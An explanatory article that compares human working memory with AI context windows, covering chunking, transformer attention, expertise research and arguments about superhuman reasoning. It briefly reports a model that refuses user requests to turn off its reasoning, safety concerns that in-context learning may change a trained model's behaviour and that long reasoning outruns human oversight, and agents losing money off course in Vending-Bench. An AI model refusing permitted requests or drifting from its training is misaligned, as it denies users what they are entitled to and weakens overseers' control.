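# Does a much larger working context give AI systems a different kind of reasoning?

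## What human working memory and an AI context window hold

Working memory is the small set of items a person can keep in mind and manipulate while doing a task, such as the digits of a phone number while dialing or the subtotal in a sum. The best-known estimates of its size are about seven items and, in later work, about four. A context window is the maximum amount of text an AI language model can take into account at one time. The leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, the units of text they read and write. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

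People disagree about what follows from that gap. Some think a system that holds so much material at once can reason in ways that people cannot. Some critics answer that expertise and written notes freed people from the limit long ago. Others argue that a context window works more like a shelf of documents than a working memory, or that a small working memory helps because it forces a thinker to generalise. The dispute matters for AI safety because people often oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning, which can now be far longer than anyone can keep in mind.

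### From seven items to four

Psychologists set working memory apart from long-term memory, the lasting store of everything a person knows. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, traces the division to William James, who in 1890 contrasted a primary memory of limited capacity with a secondary memory that has no such limit. (Older papers write of "immediate" or "short-term" memory, usually for tasks in which people only hold items and repeat them.)

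Miller (1956) arrived at the number seven, in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, through a theory that failed. In experiments on hearing, people could reliably tell apart only about six pitches, or 2.5 bits, and Miller supposed that memory might also have a fixed capacity in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits and people can repeat back about seven of them, so the capacity would be 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so the theory predicts that people can repeat back only two or three such words.

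Miller reports an experiment in which Hayes read lists aloud at one item per second and asked people to repeat them. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, or about five words, which carry about 10 bits each. They therefore held about 9 bits with the digits and about 50 with the words. A second, more elaborate experiment gave essentially the same result. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of "chunks", however much information each one contains.

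A chunk is a group of elements that long-term knowledge binds together, so that it counts as one item in working memory. Miller gives the example of someone learning telegraph code, who at first hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, words, and eventually whole phrases. The number of chunks stays about the same, but each one contains more of the message. Miller called this recoding, and described a demonstration of it by Sidney Smith. The 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 are more than any of Smith's subjects could repeat after one hearing. If they are split into threes and each triplet is converted to an ordinary digit (101 is 5, 000 is 0), they become 504716, which almost anyone can hold. Smith drilled himself on several such codes until the translation was nearly automatic, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits in a row.

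Miller did not put much weight on the number seven, which Cowan thinks was more a rhetorical device than a measurement. Ordinary memory tests let people rehearse silently and group the items as they arrive, so nobody knows how many chunks a list of seven digits makes. Cowan therefore gathered experiments that prevent rehearsal and grouping. Some briefly show more items than people have time to rehearse. Others make people repeat a single word while they take in the list. Still others measure the list length at which errors and response times suddenly jump. The results cluster at three to five chunks, with an average of about four.

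The number of items in a string depends on what the reader already knows. Cowan uses the letters "fbicbsibmirs", which are twelve items to most people but four to an American who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. The number of items people can hold also depends on the task. Cowan's figure of four leaves out experiments in which people must process items while storing them, because processing takes up some of the capacity. In one such task, people compare each new item with the one three places back, and even that is hard. A person who is reasoning about items as well as holding them can therefore probably hold fewer than four.

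None of this is settled. Cowan lists seven rival views, including that the limit is on time rather than number of items, that storage and processing have separate limits, and that no special short-term store exists. The disagreement matters less for a comparison with AI models than within psychology, since four and seven items are both tiny next to a million tokens.

### One token's path through a transformer

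Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens. If a user types "They had a picnic on the river bank", the last token is "bank". The model first replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. At this stage, the vector is the same one that "bank" would get in a sentence about mortgages.

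The vector then goes up through a stack of layers. There are 80 of them in Llama 1 65B, a model that Meta released in 2023 and the worked example in three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), an engineering post by Ximo Guanter. Each layer does two jobs. One is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. From the vector for "bank" the layer computes a query, and compares it with a key that it has computed for each token so far. A good match gives a high score. The layer also has a value for each of those tokens, which is the information on offer, and it blends the values according to the scores. In this sentence "river" would score high, and much of its value would go into the blend. In symbols, for the token at position $i$:

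$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of the token at position $j$, and $d$ is the length of a key. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one, so the output $o_i$ is an average of the values, weighted towards tokens whose keys match the query. A layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel (64 in Llama 1 65B). Each head has its own learned parameters, so it picks up different relations between tokens.

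The layer's other job is to transform the vector for "bank" with a small network, without involving any other tokens. This is one of the places where the model uses knowledge from training. The layer adds the results of both jobs to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector that began as just "bank" reflects the river, the picnic and the likely continuation. The model turns that vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, perhaps "and", and adds it to the text. Then "and" goes through the same layers.

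After processing "bank", the model discards the token's query, attention scores and residual stream. It keeps the keys and values in the key-value cache, and later tokens can access "bank" only through that cache. In Llama 1 65B, each token has a key and a value of 128 numbers each in each of 64 heads in each of 80 layers, which comes to about 1.3 million numbers, or 2.5 megabytes. The upper layers compute their keys and values from a vector that already includes information from "river", so the cached entry for "bank" contains information about the word's context as well as the word itself.

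A transformer thus keeps information in two very different places. The residual stream at a token has a fixed length, however long the document, and lasts for one pass through the layers. The cache grows with every token until the context window is full. One of the main disagreements is over which of them, if either, should be compared to human working memory.

The number of layers also limits how many steps of computation the model can do in a row before it has to produce a token. A model can do more steps by using chain of thought, which means writing out its intermediate reasoning as text before it answers. To multiply 47 by 86, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two to get 4,042. Each line goes into the cache, where later tokens can use it, much as a person uses scratch paper. Chain of thought has become standard enough that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra,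 released in November 2026, rejects requests to turn reasoning off, according to the business directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* entry.

### How large context windows have become

Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, a running log of how context windows have grown, includes Steven Johnson's recollection of starting work on Google's NotebookLM in the summer of 2022. In that era of OpenAI's GPT-3, a window held about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words. By December 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000 tokens. In February 2024, Google gave a limited group access to a million tokens with Gemini 1.5, roughly 700,000 words, or seven novels. OpenAI and Anthropic followed with million-token models during 2025.

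Since then, the leading models' context windows have stayed near one million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a million-token window according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, the same size as its predecessor's according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation. Google reported research results at 10 million tokens in 2024, and Meta claimed the same length for its Llama 4 Scout in 2025.

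A model's input and output share the same context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, divided into at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. The output limit matters here because a chain of thought counts as output, and output limits have begun to grow too. *グーグル、新AI「Gemini 4 Argon」発表、出力100万トークンへ拡大* (2026), from the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch, reports that Google raised the output limit to a million tokens with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

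The larger change since 2024 is that a long context takes much less memory and computation. By three.dev's estimate, a model the size of Llama 1 65B would have needed about 130 terabytes of memory before 2022 to read a million tokens, on top of its own weights. Nearly all of that would have held a table with one attention score for every pair of tokens. A method called FlashAttention removed the need to store the table, which left 2.5 terabytes of cache. Later designs let heads share keys and values, stored them in compressed form, and used fewer bits for each number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model from September 2026 that also shares one cache among several layers and needs 890 bytes per token, or 890 megabytes for the full million. That is 437 times less per token than the company's first model needed. In this model, going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million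 raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. Part of the reduction comes from attending to only a selection of the million tokens available at each step. The model always attends to the most recent tokens, and an indexing step picks out the entries that look most relevant from the rest.

### Why a million divided by four means nothing

Tokens and chunks are unrelated units, so dividing a model's million tokens by a person's four chunks doesn't show that the model's working memory is 250,000 times larger.

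A doctor who keeps "heart failure" in mind holds one chunk, but it gives quick access to years of training about causes, symptoms and drugs. A token may be only a comma, or the second half of a word that the first half had already made obvious. Miller saw that units were a problem even within psychology. People who repeated five words had also repeated about fifteen speech sounds, and Miller conceded that nothing in the logic of the experiment makes five the right count. If the count can change threefold for the same feat of memory, comparing it with a number of tokens can't give a meaningful ratio.

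Tokens are also an inconsistent measure of how much a model stores. Llama 1 65B keeps about 2.5 megabytes in its cache for each token, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps 890 bytes, nearly 3,000 times less. The smaller cache doesn't imply a weaker grasp of the text, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a much newer and more capable model.

The two figures also come from different kinds of measurement. Cowan's four is the number of items people still get right when an experimenter prevents rehearsal and grouping and limits their use of long-term memory as far as possible. The million is the number of tokens a model can take as input, which doesn't show how many it can use well. A comparable human figure would have to include everything a person can use to work on a problem, including long-term memory and the documents open on the desk. Nobody has a number for that, but it would certainly be higher than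 four.

The difference between people and models could still be enormous. Measuring it requires giving a person and a model the same task and the same material, then comparing what each can do with it.

### Four meanings of "qualitatively different"

The claim that a large context window gives a model a different kind of reasoning can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

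A different kind of reasoning can mean a difference in principle, where models solve problems that people could not solve given any amount of time. Whether this is true depends almost entirely on what people may use. If they must work in their heads, many problems qualify, such as long division with enough digits. If they have unlimited paper, time and patience, none do, because a transformer performs ordinary arithmetic. A person could carry out every step by hand and reach the model's answer, possibly without understanding it.

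A difference in practice is a weaker and much more plausible claim. It means that people could solve the problem, but not in a useful amount of time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion of its parameters for each token it writes, with about one multiplication per parameter. Working out a single token by hand, at one multiplication per second, day and night, would take about 500 years. Reading is a much less extreme case. At 250 words a minute, a person can read the 700,000 words of a full context window in about 47 hours. Relating the parts to one another is harder. If the sentences average 20 words, there are 35,000 of them and more than 600 million pairs, and checking one pair per second for contradictions, without a break, would take 19 years. In practice, people narrow the search by using indexes and their knowledge of what is likely to conflict, and a model has to do more than compute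 attention scores to check for contradictions. A difference in practice therefore has to be measured against people who work as cleverly as they can with their usual tools.

The claim can also be that people and models get the same answers by different methods. An untrained person repeats nine binary digits by remembering the digits themselves, while Smith repeated forty by remembering a code for them and translating it back. Smith's method was different and the result was far better, yet nobody would say that Smith had acquired a new kind of mind. A model with the forty digits in its context window repeats them correctly by a third method, attending to each digit in the cache. Differences in method are probably the easiest of the four to establish, and they imply the least about what people can or cannot do.

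The final difference is in intelligibility, where models reach results that people cannot understand even after the fact. This does not follow from any of the other three. Finding the factors of a very large number can take a prohibitive amount of computation, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Conversely, a chain of thought might have ten thousand steps, each obvious to a competent reader, and still leave that reader unable to say why the conclusion holds. Understanding also comes in degrees, and a team with good software may understand a result that one person with a printout cannot.

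## The case that a larger working memory makes a different kind of thinker

Nick Bostrom makes this case briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. One of the advantages is storage. People can hold only four or five chunks in working memory, and Bostrom expects better hardware to make larger working memories possible. He writes that minds with larger working memories might "intuitively grasp complex relationships that humans can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation".

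Suppose someone has to seat forty wedding guests so that nobody sits beside a rival or a former spouse. Most people would write the names on slips of paper, move one guest, check the neighbors, find a new problem and move another. A mind that could hold all forty guests and their quarrels in working memory might see a good arrangement without this trial and error, as anyone can with four guests. The person with the slips of paper usually finds a good arrangement too, so Bostrom's claim is mostly about method and speed, and doesn't imply that digital minds would solve problems that people can't solve at all.

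Bostrom hedges the claim with "might" and warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM, the fast memory that holds the data a machine is using. Most of the other advantages on the list, such as faster components and the ability to copy a mind, don't depend on working memory, so Bostrom's wider case for superintelligence would hold even if this claim were wrong.

### Larger mental simulations

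Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reaches a similar conclusion from research on human experts. On Sotala's account, experts learn a large stock of patterns through practice and feedback, and can use them to imagine how a situation will unfold. A firefighter planning a rescue, for example, imagines attaching a harness at different points on a person's body and works out whether it would pull dangerously hard. The psychologist Gary Klein put the usual limit of these mental simulations at about three causal factors and six steps, and suspected that working memory was the reason. An AI system with a larger working memory might run far more detailed simulations. It could also make every part of a simulation explicit, then compare each part with what happened and correct it.

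Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest led by Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for events such as Greece staying in the EU or Russian forces entering Kharkiv by a certain date. The project scored each forecast from 0 to 2, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.5, while one who gives an event an 80% chance gets 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. The best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, averaged 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' average had fallen to 0.07. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

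Superforecasters worked partly by considering many ways an event could come about. One question was whether tests on the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, would find polonium. Bill Flack, a superforecaster, first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. He then listed the ways the tests could come back positive: Israel could have poisoned Arafat, Palestinian enemies could have done it, or someone could have contaminated the remains later. Each additional way made a positive result more likely. A person has to investigate such possibilities one by one without losing track of the whole. Sotala suggests that an AI system could investigate them in parallel while a main process combined the results.

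Another superforecaster, asked whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production, listed several considerations for and against and ended with "Feels no-ish, 80%". Sotala takes this as a sign that the forecaster could name the factors but couldn't work out how they would interact. A larger working memory ought to help most with problems of this kind.

The evidence for this argument is weaker than it first seems. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions, and Sotala infers that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. In one of Klein's cases, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using just inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts could name only two factors and ran no simulation. Sotala concludes that even a slightly larger simulation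 can make predictions much more accurate, but choosing the right factors may matter more than having room for many. Unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government was less willing to close failing plants than it had promised. The professor lacked that knowledge about the government, and room for a fourth factor in working memory would not have supplied it.

Some skeptics also argue that small errors in a forecast grow with time, so extra thinking can't improve predictions beyond some horizon. Sotala accepts this, but sees no reason to believe that people are already close to that limit.

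Sotala's most important concession is that adding RAM to a computer simulating a human brain would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory. One hypothesis is that people differ in working memory because some are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. If so, a larger working memory requires better software as well as more storage, and we can't tell from the size of a model's context window alone how much of the advantage it has.

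### Working memory and intelligence among people

People with more working memory reason better, as we would expect if a larger working memory makes a better thinker. Psychologists usually compare working memory with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on specific knowledge. A typical test of fluid intelligence shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the person has to work out the rule and choose the missing shape. To measure working memory, researchers often have people remember a list of words while solving an equation between one word and the next.

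The size of the correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence is in dispute. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) describe one meta-analysis of 86 samples that found an average of 0.48. Another found 0.72. It combined 14 data sets from studies that gave people several tests of each ability and estimated what those tests had in common, which removes much of the noise in any single test. A reanalysis that corrected some of its methods found 0.85. Conway, Getz and colleagues quote both of the higher figures in *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the three estimates come to about 23%, 52% and 72%, and at the highest of these, fluid intelligence would be mostly the same thing as working memory.

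Part of the correlation between working memory and intelligence may be an artifact. Some early studies used arithmetic to measure both, so a person who was good at arithmetic would have done well on both for that reason alone. Motivation could have a similar effect, since people who don't care about the tests will do badly on all of them. The correlation also can't show whether working memory causes intelligence or the reverse.

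Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 people a standard reasoning test while making them do one of four other tasks, each designed to occupy a particular part of working memory. Scores fell when the extra task occupied the part that controls attention, and this accounted for 15% of the variation in scores. In a second study, they paired the same extra tasks with tests of working memory instead, and the interference accounted for 40% of the variation. Working memory therefore seems to contribute to reasoning, but if reasoning were little more than working memory, the interference should have disrupted both kinds of test about equally.

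An experiment like this can only show that people reason worse when they lose working memory, whereas the claim about AI is that having more would improve reasoning. The closest human test is to train people's working memory. In an early study, Jaeggi and colleagues had people practice for about 25 minutes a day on a task that requires comparing each new item with one from several places earlier. After 8 to 19 days, they had improved on a reasoning test, and those who had practiced for longer improved more. But the comparison group had done no training, so some of the gain could have come from the trained group's expectations or extra effort. In a later experiment with better controls, people who trained for 20 days improved by 44% on the practice task but did not get better at reasoning.

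Larger reviews show the same pattern. Hagemann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 87 studies in which training raised scores on the practiced tasks by about 0.8 standard deviations and on other tests of working memory by about 0.3. Gains on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic were below 0.1. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, report similar results from another meta-analysis, limited to the kind of task that Jaeggi and colleagues used. Some earlier meta-analyses had found wider benefits, but researchers who reanalyzed two of them attributed those findings to biased methods. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call it "crystal-clear" that training of this kind does not carry over to abilities unlike the ones people practiced.

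Those results count against brain-training software, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of a larger working memory. If the correlation of 0.72 were entirely causal, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory should raise fluid intelligence by about 0.2, and the reviews find much less. Either working memory affects fluid intelligence less than the correlation suggests, or the training never enlarged working memory.

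The second explanation seems more likely. Rodas and colleagues note that people can improve on a test by using their existing capacity more efficiently. Studies of differences among people who hold about four chunks also can't show what a mind that held five hundred would be like.

### People and other animals

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, attribute the difference between human intelligence and that of other species to a general increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They reject explanations based on a special adaptation for language, tools or social life. If they are right, human evolution is a case in which more capacity produced a different kind of thinker.

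They use a model of rule learning to show how a difference in degree could become a difference in kind. The learner sees a sequence and looks for a short program that would produce it. For "abbabbabb", the program could be to pair a "b" with another "b", put an "a" in front, and repeat the result three times. The learner can then continue the sequence for as long as it likes. It has found a pattern in a sequence $s$ only if some program $p$ that produces $s$ is shorter than $s$ itself:

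$$\min_{p \,\to\, s} |p| < |s|$$

Very short sequences generally fail this condition. Any rule that produces "ab" is at least as long as "ab", so the learner can do no better than memorize it. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's calculations, rules shorter than the data began to appear only once the learner could use more than four or five items. Below that, even a perfect learner would find little structure in the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition* makes the same point more simply, saying that an animal has to remember at least four items to recognize "ABAB" as a pattern.

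This supplies a mechanism for Bostrom's claim, but the model's threshold is at a very low memory capacity, which people already meet or exceed. A learner with more memory can find longer patterns, but the model doesn't imply another sudden change at fifty items or at a million. Cantlon and Piantadosi do believe that some rules are too long or complex for people to comprehend. A system with more capacity might find them, although people might also find some with paper and software.

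Experiments have found large gaps between humans and other primates. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of three with 90% accuracy, while children aged three to five needed about 203. When asked to repeat a sequence of locations, baboons did reliably better than chance with three or four locations, and people did so with up to six. In a card game where players turn over pairs to find matches, chimpanzees and macaques struggled to keep track of even four cards, while people could manage twelve. But chimpanzees that had practiced for a year at recalling the positions of briefly flashed numerals performed within the human range with five numerals, though not with six.

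The neuroscientist Daniel Bor gave a different explanation in *The Ravenous Brain* (2012). According to The Marginalian's review of the book, *The Science of “Chunking,” Working Memory, and How Pattern Recognition Fuels Creativity*, a monkey can hold three or four items in working memory and a person about four, although the monkey's brain is a fifteenth of the size. A difference of one item at most could hardly explain mathematics or music. Bor attributes them to chunking, in which people constantly search for structure, pack what they find into chunks, and combine those into larger chunks, so each of the four items can contain far more.

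Cantlon and Piantadosi's data don't rule this out, because many of the tests let people group what they see. In the test with locations, people seem to have remembered the distances between neighboring locations as well as the locations themselves, which is a form of grouping. The two accounts also overlap. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that words help people pack ideas into chunks, and they report that chimpanzees compare relations better once they have learned a symbol for "same". But they think greater capacity is what allowed people to acquire so many symbols.

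The disagreement affects where to look for an advantage in AI systems. If Bor is right, a model would gain more from better concepts, which it acquires mainly in training, than from a longer context window. Cantlon and Piantadosi consider capacity decisive, but they mean more than the amount of material available at one time. They include how quickly a brain learns and how well its systems share information, and the length of a context window measures neither.

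### What a model gains from a longer context

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the argument to language models in early 2024, soon after Google announced Gemini 1.5. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, he suggested that such models were already superhuman in one sense, since no person can keep a million tokens in mind while solving a problem, "remembering and integrating all the information, an entire code base". Douglas, who had worked on Gemini, generally agreed. A new programmer can take weeks to learn how a company's software fits together, and he thought a long context window solved that problem almost instantly.

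Douglas's evidence was that Gemini became much better at predicting the next token in a code base when it had more of the code in context, an improvement developers would normally expect only from a much larger model. The gain is real, but better prediction doesn't require the model to integrate the whole code base. Suppose a program calls a function named "send_invoice", and the definition, 300,000 tokens earlier, shows that it takes a customer number and a date. A model that finds the definition can predict the next few tokens almost perfectly by looking up that one fact, as a programmer could with a text search. To support Patel's claim, a test would need questions whose answers depend on many distant parts of the code at once.

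A long context can also work as training data. Douglas described research that treats learning from examples in context as a form of gradient descent, the procedure that developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent starts with a guess and corrects it in small steps, each of which reduces the error on the examples. Take the simple task of predicting a number $y$ from an input $x$, where $y$ is proportional to $x$. If the first guess is that $y$ is always zero, then after one step the prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

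$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ is the step size. This is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Apart from the exponentials, attention does much the same thing, with $x_q$ as the query, each $x_i$ as a key and each $y_i$ as a value. Further layers can carry out further steps. If the context gives the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the step size is 0.2, the prediction for an input of 3 is 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three, getting closer each time to the right answer of 6.

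The exercise shows how a transformer could learn something from its context without any change to its parameters, though learning to translate or program from examples is far messier. If models learn this way, more room for examples would mean more learning, which is a better argument for long contexts than storage alone. People learn from examples too, but a model can take in thousands of them in one reading and still consult each one exactly. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic who joined the conversation, saw a safety problem in this, because a model that learns from its context may in effect become a different model from the one its developers trained to be harmless.

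Later in the conversation, Douglas was more doubtful about what long contexts do for reasoning. Planes and birds both fly, but planes can do things that birds can't. Douglas said a long context might similarly give a model a working memory that people can't have and still not be "the key thing towards actual reasoning". A few minutes later, Douglas also compared the residual stream to working memory, which shows how loosely even specialists use the term.

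Patel wondered whether short contexts kept AI agents from doing jobs that take hours or weeks. Douglas blamed reliability. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will do so 90% of the time. A longer context window improves those odds only if it makes the individual steps more reliable.

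Later developments fit Douglas's view fairly well. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than Gemini 1.5, but their context windows are about the same size, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than larger windows. Context could still be important, because newer models may use the same window much better, and they fill part of it with their own chains of thought.

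Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has argued that the largest benefits would need far longer contexts. People learn thousands of small lessons on the job about what works, and a model could do the same if its whole work history stayed in context. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens can hold only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, while ten billion could hold eight months. Text is much more compact. If a worker reads and thinks the equivalent of 100,000 tokens a day, a million tokens would cover ten days, and 40 million would cover more than a year. Longer contexts would also allow longer chains of thought, which would make it possible to train models on tasks that take weeks.

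Epoch AI expected these benefits to arrive fairly soon because context lengths had been growing about 30-fold a year. That growth has since stalled. Epoch AI also acknowledged that a model can become incoherent long before its context window is full. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a small vending-machine business, some models went off course and lost large sums with plenty of room left in their windows.

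## The case that expertise and written notes already free people from the limit

Bostrom and Sotala compare a digital mind with a person who can hold about four chunks in working memory. People rarely do serious work with only those four chunks. A chess master or a tax lawyer draws on years of stored knowledge, and almost anyone with a hard problem writes things down. Some critics conclude that the limit is real but no longer determines what people can work out.

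### What a chess master sees in five seconds

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what made chess masters better than weaker players. After looking at a position for about five seconds, masters could set it up again from memory almost perfectly, which weaker players couldn't do. But the masters didn't seem to consider more moves or search further ahead.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board. The master then put an average of 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three placed fewer pieces correctly than the beginner had with real positions.

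The master's advantage therefore came from knowledge of chess, not from a larger working memory. If a master can remember 20 pieces with room for only about five chunks, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. One chunk might be a castled king with the pawns in front of it. On Chase and Simon's account, working memory holds only a label for each chunk, and long-term memory supplies the pieces. The master also complained that it was hard to get the "sense" of positions taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. With a set of quieter positions, all three players did better, and the master's score rose from 62% to 81%.

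Chess experts keep a small advantage even on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random boards, and in 12 of them the strongest players remembered more than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which tested only one master, but textbooks went on to teach that experts lose their whole advantage on random material. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, remember about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one.

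Gobet and Simon think masters know so many patterns that a few turn up on random boards by chance. Hambrick's (1998) summary of research on expert memory gives an estimate of up to 100,000 patterns. If Gobet and Simon are right, masters' small advantage on random boards also comes from knowledge.

### How one student learned to repeat 80 digits

Chunking alone soon reaches a limit. Someone who can keep four groups of four digits in order can repeat 16 digits. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that more than 230 hours of practice raised the digit span of a college student, SF, from 7 to 79. Digit span is the number of digits a person can repeat after one hearing.

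Chase and Ericsson explain how he did it in *Skilled Memory* (1980). An experimenter read out random digits at one per second. The next list was one digit longer if SF repeated them correctly and one digit shorter if he didn't. After each list he described what he had been thinking. For four days he did about as well as anyone would, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped. SF was a serious long-distance runner, and he had begun to turn the digits into running times.

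Suppose the experimenter reads out 3492573289694670518. SF has decided in advance how to divide the list: two groups of four digits, two groups of three, and whatever remains. He might then deal with it like this:

| Digits | What SF makes of them | Where he puts them |
|---|---|---|
| 3492 | 3:49.2, nearly a world record for the mile | First cluster, first place |
| 5732 | 57:32, a time for ten miles | First cluster, second place |
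| 896 | 89.6 years old, a very old man | Second cluster, first place |
| 946 | 9:46, a time for two miles | Second cluster, second place |
| 70518 | Nothing yet | He repeats them silently |

When SF hears 3 and then 4, he can already tell the group is a running time, probably for a mile. The 9 makes it close to the world record, and the 2 gives the tenths of a second. He connects this near-record mile with the first position in a plan of the list. As the next digits arrive, he holds on to their sounds for a few seconds until he can deal with them.

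To recall the list, SF goes through the places in order. The first place reminds him of the near-record mile, which gives him 3492, and he continues until he reaches the five digits he has been repeating. He never has to keep all 19 digits in mind. When Chase and Ericsson interrupted him at random points in a list, they found that his working memory contained only the latest one to three digits, the group before them, and the meaning he was giving that group.

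Chase and Ericsson call the plan a retrieval structure, and it is what took SF past the ceiling. Like other people, he could keep only three or four groups in order. When he ran into that limit, at about 18 digits, he began to combine groups into clusters. Later the clusters became too full, and he added another level. If each group has $g$ digits, each cluster has at most $b$ members, and the plan has $k$ levels, then it has room for

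$$N = g \, b^{k}$$

digits. With four digits to a group and four members to a cluster, one level has room for 16 digits, two for 64 and three for 256. A small working memory limits how many branches the plan can have at each point, but SF could extend the plan by adding levels.

The drawback is that retrieval takes time. In tests with 30-digit lists, SF took almost 7 seconds to name the group at a given place. Naming the group before or after another took 4.4 seconds if both were in the same cluster and 10.1 seconds if they weren't.

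Chase and Ericsson tested their explanation by giving SF lists that he couldn't turn into running times. His span at first fell almost to its original level, then partly recovered as he found new tricks, such as converting 564 from the impossible time 5:64 to 6:04. When every group was a possible running time, his span rose from about 15 digits to more than 19. They also had him recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before he recalled a list, which should disrupt anything he was remembering by repeating it to himself. He lost almost nothing except the last group, so the rest was probably in long-term memory.

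Two other people show how much the retrieval structure matters. One turned digits into dates and times, so that 9365342 became 3:42 p.m. on September 3, 1965. Her codes seemed as good as SF's, but she had no plan for keeping them in order and never got beyond about 18 digits. The other was a runner whom Chase and Ericsson taught SF's whole method. After 75 hours he was slightly ahead of SF at the same stage. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist* (2017) describes a more recent memorist, FW, who outdid earlier digit-span experts with well-known memory techniques and training for speed.

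SF's working memory itself does not seem to have grown. In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson (1979) report that when they switched him to letters after three months of practice with digits, he could repeat only about six. Even with digits, he never put more than five into one code or more than four groups into one cluster.

### From remembering to reasoning

Someone recalling digits only has to repeat them, but a chess player or a doctor has to reason with what they remember. In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended the explanation to such reasoning tasks with a theory of long-term working memory, an expert's trained ability to store material in long-term memory and retrieve it almost immediately.

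Experts can use long-term memory to extend their working memory by connecting new material to what they already know and choosing cues they can produce again when they need the material. Psychologists had thought long-term memory was too slow and unreliable for this. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise* (Delaney, 2018) cites a 1980 textbook example in which people forgot half of a list of learned pairs within 48 seconds. But those pairs were unrelated, so people had little to connect them with.

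*The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, by Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, treats reading as a form of expert performance. Someone on page 200 of a novel reads that the widow has burned the letter, and knows at once which letter, who wrote it and why it matters. None of this was in working memory a moment earlier. The sentence supplied cues that retrieved it from long-term memory.

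If experts keep their place in long-term memory, interruptions shouldn't do much harm. Delaney reports that most interruptions have no effect on reasoning in chess, and even long and demanding ones have only small effects. The evidence from reading is more mixed, since long interruptions reduce comprehension, at least for people with low working memory capacity.

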